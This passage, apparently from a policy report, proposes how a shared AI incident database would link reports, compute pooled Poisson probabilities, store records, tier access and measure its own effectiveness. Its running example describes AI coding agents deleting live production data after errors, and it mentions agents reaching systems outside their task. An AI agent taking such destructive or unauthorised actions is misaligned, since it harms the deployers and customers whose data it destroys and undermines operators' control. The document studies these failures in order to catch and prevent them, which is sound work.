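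An analyst reads the candidates and decides which links to make, because about half the links made by Zhang and colleagues' classifier were wrong. This costs more than leaving the decision to software. If checking the 20 candidates for each report takes an hour, 5,000 reports a year would occupy three or four analysts who each spend 1,500 hours a year on reviews. A second analyst independently checks any link that would trigger an alert.

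Each link has a label for its kind: same incident, same mechanism, same model, same supplier or similar harm. It also has a level of confidence:

- **Possible:** the descriptions are alike, but the logs are missing or unclear.
- **Probable:** the logs show the same steps.
- **Confirmed:** an investigation or a replay of both incidents supports the link.
- **Rejected:** an analyst found that the link was wrong. The record stays so that the software does not keep suggesting it.

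*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* argues that some uncertainty about causes is unavoidable. One set of labels in that database already separates known causes from potential ones. The analyst records the two deletions as separate incidents involving the same model and probably the same mechanism.

For a failure this serious, two incidents at different organisations are enough to trigger an alert to the model's developer and every member that uses the model. The operator can send it to the right members only if they have listed their models, tools and outside testers. A member that considers its list a trade secret could instead receive all alerts and use its own software to pick out the relevant ones. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, propose a similar centre for flaws that researchers discover. They observe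 that researchers often tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several.

The alert describes the mechanism without naming either firm or its customers. It advises members to search their logs for delete commands that closely follow an error, and to remove live passwords from places where agents can find them. It also gives the confidence level for the link between the incidents, so that members don't mistake a probable link for a proven one.

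Each member then records whether it found nothing, fixed a weakness, discovered an incident of its own or decided that the alert did not apply. If a member has not answered after ten working days, the operator records "no response", which is different from a report of no problems. A member that finds another deletion files a new report.

Suppose that a month later the clinics' firm discovers that an employee had told the agent to reset all tables every night. The firm corrects its report. The incident keeps its number, an analyst changes the mechanism link to "rejected", and everyone who received the alert gets the correction. The advice about passwords is still sound, but the database no longer records two failures of this type for the model.

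The developer could also have appealed against the link. During an appeal, the record shows that the link is in dispute, and someone who did not take part in the original decision reviews the link within 20 working days. At Cifas, by contrast, people must first complain to the firm that accused them. Earlier versions of the record stay on file so a developer can prove what it knew and when.

### Finding a pattern in scattered reports

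Some failures are too common to justify an alert each time they recur. For example, an agent may occasionally send a file to the wrong customer, and analysts need to know whether this is happening more often than usual. Pooling reports from several organisations can reveal an increase that no single organisation would notice.

Suppose five organisations each expect 0.2 incidents of this type per quarter, or one every 15 months. In one quarter, each has an incident. If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, the number in a quarter follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly k incidents when λ are expected is:

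P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

For one organisation, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%. That is unremarkable, and the organisation would have little reason to look further. The sum of independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count, so the five organisations together expect one incident. The chance of five or more is:

1 − e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24) = 0.0037

The probability of this happening by chance is about 0.4%, or roughly one quarter in 270. The five organisations have good reason to look for a common cause, such as a recent model update.

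However, the five reports may not describe five events. If a deployer, its customer and a software supplier all reported the same misdirected file, there were only three events. The chance of three or more is 1 − e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + 1/2), or 8%, so this would happen about once every three years. Analysts therefore have to merge duplicate reports before counting events, without merging reports of separate incidents.

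| Situation | Expected incidents | Observed | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation alone | 0.2 | 1 | 18% |
| Five organisations, five events | 1 | 5 | 0.4% |
| Five organisations, five reports of three events | 1 | 3 | 8% |
| Five organisations, five events, after use has doubled | 2 | 5 | 5% |

The last row shows why the operator needs to know how much members use their agents. If use doubles, the expected number of incidents also doubles, and five incidents are less unusual. More complete reporting has the same effect, for example when members file more of their incidents after a news story.

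The expected number of incidents is uncertain. If the database has recorded eight incidents in the past eight quarters, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.4 to 2 per quarter. New failure types have no history, so analysts would have to judge them by severity and the quality of the link between reports.

A low probability is also weaker evidence of a real change when the operator tests many failure types. If each of 300 types has a 0.4% chance of a false alarm each quarter, the operator can expect about one false alarm a quarter. At 8%, there would be 24. An analyst should therefore reread the incidents behind an unusual count before anyone sends an alert.

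### Where to keep the records

There are at least three ways to arrange the data. With a central store, members send their reports and logs to one operator. With a federated search, each member keeps its own records and runs software that responds to queries from the others. With third-party matching, members send only coded fields to a neutral organisation, which tells them when their codes match.

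CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* uses "federated" differently, to describe a single reporting standard that a government body prescribes. A federated search would also need such a standard, but adopting the standard doesn't require adopting federated search.

The ratings below are judgements based on how each arrangement works, not measurements:

| | Central store | Federated search | Third party matching codes |
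|---|---|---|---|
| **Leakage** | Highest: one theft could expose every member's logs | A theft exposes one member, but each search reveals something about the searcher's own problem | Lowest, though a match still tells members about each other |
| **Cost** | Mostly the operator's | Highest for members, who all have to maintain search software | Low for the operator, but members must learn to code incidents |
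| **Missed links** | Fewest among the reports that members send | More, because of unanswered searches, deleted logs and inconsistent records | Most, if firms code the same mechanism differently |

In a federated search, the clinics' firm would ask other members whether they had seen an agent delete live data after an error. To answer, the retailer's software firm would have to keep its system running and its records searchable. If members' systems respond to only 80% of searches, a fifth of the possible links are lost before any records are compared. The five scattered incidents in the pooling example might also go unnoticed, because an organisation with only one incident would have no reason to search.

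Third-party matching depends on consistent coding. If two firms describe the same mechanism with four codes, and agree on each code 80% of the time independently of the others, all four codes will match in only 41% of true repeats. Requiring only three codes to match raises this to 82%, but also produces more false candidates. Methods for comparing encoded records could hide the codes from the third party, but would not make the firms' coding more consistent.

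The best choice is probably a mix of central and local storage. A neutral operator would hold the short reports and the codes, which its own analysts would assign. Members would send the part of the log that shows the failure and would have to preserve the rest in case a reviewer needs it. This would miss some links that a complete central store would find, but a thief would get much less, and cautious companies might be more willing to join. Companies can already report attacks on AI systems confidentially to a neutral recipient, through a site run by the non-profit MITRE, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*.

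Companies should also only have to write each report once. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. By contrast, the US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of spills, rail accidents and other emergencies and passes them to the right agencies. An AI incident database could similarly forward a report to a regulator when the company must by law file one.

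Wei and Heim point to nuclear power as an example of how to link reporting between countries. Countries generally need a national reporting system before they can join the international one, and the national systems pass on only the lessons that apply elsewhere. An AI database could exchange failure types and permanent numbers in the same way, while full reports stay in the country where the company filed them.

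### Who could see what

Different users need different parts of a record. The following tiers would give each group enough to act on without letting everyone read everything:

| User | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Deployers | Their own reports, alerts, and a search of anonymous failure types | No names or logs from other deployers |
| Developers and other suppliers | Coded records of incidents involving their products, and redacted logs if the deployer agrees | No details of competitors' incidents |
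| Regulators | Full reports that the law requires; counts and failure types from voluntary reports | No names from voluntary reports unless a law or court order requires them |
| Researchers | Coded records and redacted logs, on the operator's computers and after approval | No downloads of logs and no attempts to identify companies |
| Public | A short notice for each confirmed failure type, with the number of incidents, advice and later corrections | No details of a flaw that attackers could still exploit |

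An evaluator such as Irregular would count as a supplier when its test environment was involved in an incident, and could file its own reports like any other member. The operator would directly notify organisations that had suffered harm, because they should not have to find out from a public notice.

The regulators' access tier is the hardest to settle, because full access would discourage voluntary reports, while no access could leave a dangerous product unnoticed until someone dies. Giving regulators counts and failure types would let them spot a problem and use their own powers to demand records from the companies. Only legislation could make the access limits in the table dependable, because without it a court might order the database operator to hand over its files.

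Removing names may not be enough to hide a company's identity, especially a frontier developer's. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from anonymised data. If only one or two companies could fit the description in a public notice, the operator should therefore delay the notice or make it more general unless those companies agree to publication, even though some lessons would then reach the public late.

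### Objections

Criminals and hostile governments would have reason to steal the database, because it would show which AI systems fail and how. A thief could take less if members kept most of each log themselves, and what was stolen would be less useful if company identities were stored separately from the descriptions. But the index would still list weaknesses that some members had not yet fixed. For the few flaws that could cause great damage, the operator should store only a code and a contact until a fix is available. Analysts would miss some links to those flaws, but that seems acceptable given the risk.

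Near misses could overwhelm the analysts. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm, and another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. If members had 100 harmful incidents a year and reported 300 near misses for each, the analysts would receive 30,000 near-miss reports a year. At an hour per report, reviewing them would take 20 people.

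The operator could ask for near-miss reports only in selected categories, such as agents that reach systems outside their task. Analysts would read reports of harmful incidents first, then near misses with logs, and only a sample of the rest. Members of the public could also file reports, but a report without supporting evidence would not trigger an alert. Software can now write a convincing false report in seconds, so the operator would need to confirm that the sender exists and has some connection with the event.

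These filters would exclude some useful warnings. The rules also have to be precise, because companies exploit vague ones. Some US states did not require companies to report thefts of encrypted data, and companies used this exemption even when the thieves had also taken the key. States that closed the loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches, according to a study that Wei and Heim cite.

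A shared database could lead people to blame the wrong developer, because a popular model will appear in many incidents even if it is no worse than its rivals. Suppose that 60% of coding agents use one model. If the choice of model made no difference, we would expect that model to be involved in six of ten reported deletions, and the chance of nine or more would be about 5%. Nine would therefore be more suspicious, but the deployers using that model might also give their agents riskier permissions.

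The database should never publish rankings of models by number of incidents. An alert can name a model so that its users know to check their systems, but it should state whether anyone has shown that the model caused the failure. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) records that the AI Incident Database already lists "alleged" developers and deployers. The operator should give a company a chance to reply before naming it in a public notice, but should not wait for the reply if people are in immediate danger.

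Large companies that help write the rules could shape them in their own favour. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat helped to draft SAFE. Companies of this size have the staff to attend meetings and an interest in which incidents count. A large developer might favour a definition that treats most failures as deployers' mistakes. Wei and Heim warn that if AI companies cooperated with their regulator as closely as aviation companies do, this could raise concerns that the industry would control the regulator.

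The Linux Foundation promises that no vendor or part of the industry would control SAFE's findings. To make such a promise credible, developers should hold only a minority of seats on the governing board, alongside small deployers, independent researchers and representatives of those harmed. Fees could depend on revenue, with a cap on how much of the budget any one company provides. The board would publish every change to the definitions, with reasons. The operator would still need large developers to provide model versions and help replay incidents. Aviation's reporting system involved the industry early in its design, which Wei and Heim count among the reasons for its success.

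### Measuring whether it works

The number of reports would be a poor measure of the database's success, as it was for the unemployment hub. The operator should publish at least three other measures.

The share of links that analysts miss is hard to measure because nobody has a list of all the correct links. The operator can create a set of known links by planting test reports. A separate team takes incidents whose causes are well established, writes new reports of them with different names, dates and wording, and files these without telling the analysts. If the analysts link 40 of 50 planted reports to the right incident, they have missed 20%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

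The team should measure same-incident and same-failure links separately, because same-failure links are harder to identify. It should also plant reports that look alike but have different causes, to count false links. Someone has to remove all planted reports before they affect an alert or a published total. The test is only as realistic as the planted reports, and it can't show how often analysts miss a kind of failure that nobody has recognised.

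Speed matters most after the second incident, when a pattern first becomes visible. The operator should measure the time from that incident to the alert and divide it into stages. In the clinics' case it might look like this:

| Stage | Working days |
|---|---|
| From the deletion to its discovery | 1 |
| From discovery to the report | 4 |
| From the report to a reviewed link | 3 |
| From the link to the alert | 1 |
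| **Total** | **9** |

Timing each stage shows where delays could be reduced. If discovery takes seven months, as it did with Claude's breach in January 2026, hiring more analysts will do little to speed up alerts. The operator should publish the delay for the slowest tenth of cases as well as the median, because a few very late alerts could cause most of the harm.

The third measure is the share of alerts that members act on. Suppose an alert goes to 40 members, of whom 30 check their systems, 12 find the weakness, and 10 fix it. The alert led to a check in 75% of cases and a fix in 25%, and two members still have a known problem. The total should include the 10 members that did not respond, because leaving them out would make the alert look more effective. Members could inflate these figures by claiming checks or fixes they did not make, so the operator should ask a random sample for evidence.

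These measures would also help the operator keep its members. They are less likely to leave, as some railway companies did, if the operator can show which weaknesses its alerts uncovered.

Measuring how many incidents the database misses requires a separate check against an independent list. One study estimated that American reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. No comparable list exists for AI failures, but auditors could search a random sample of members' support tickets and count the reportable incidents that never reached the database.

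These figures would not prove that the database prevents harm. To test that, the operator could send alerts about minor failures to a randomly chosen half of the affected members first and to the other half two weeks later. If the first group had fewer repeats during those two weeks, the alerts probably helped. Minor failures are often rare at any one company, so the operator might need to combine results from many alerts to detect a difference. It should send alerts about serious failures to all affected members immediately.
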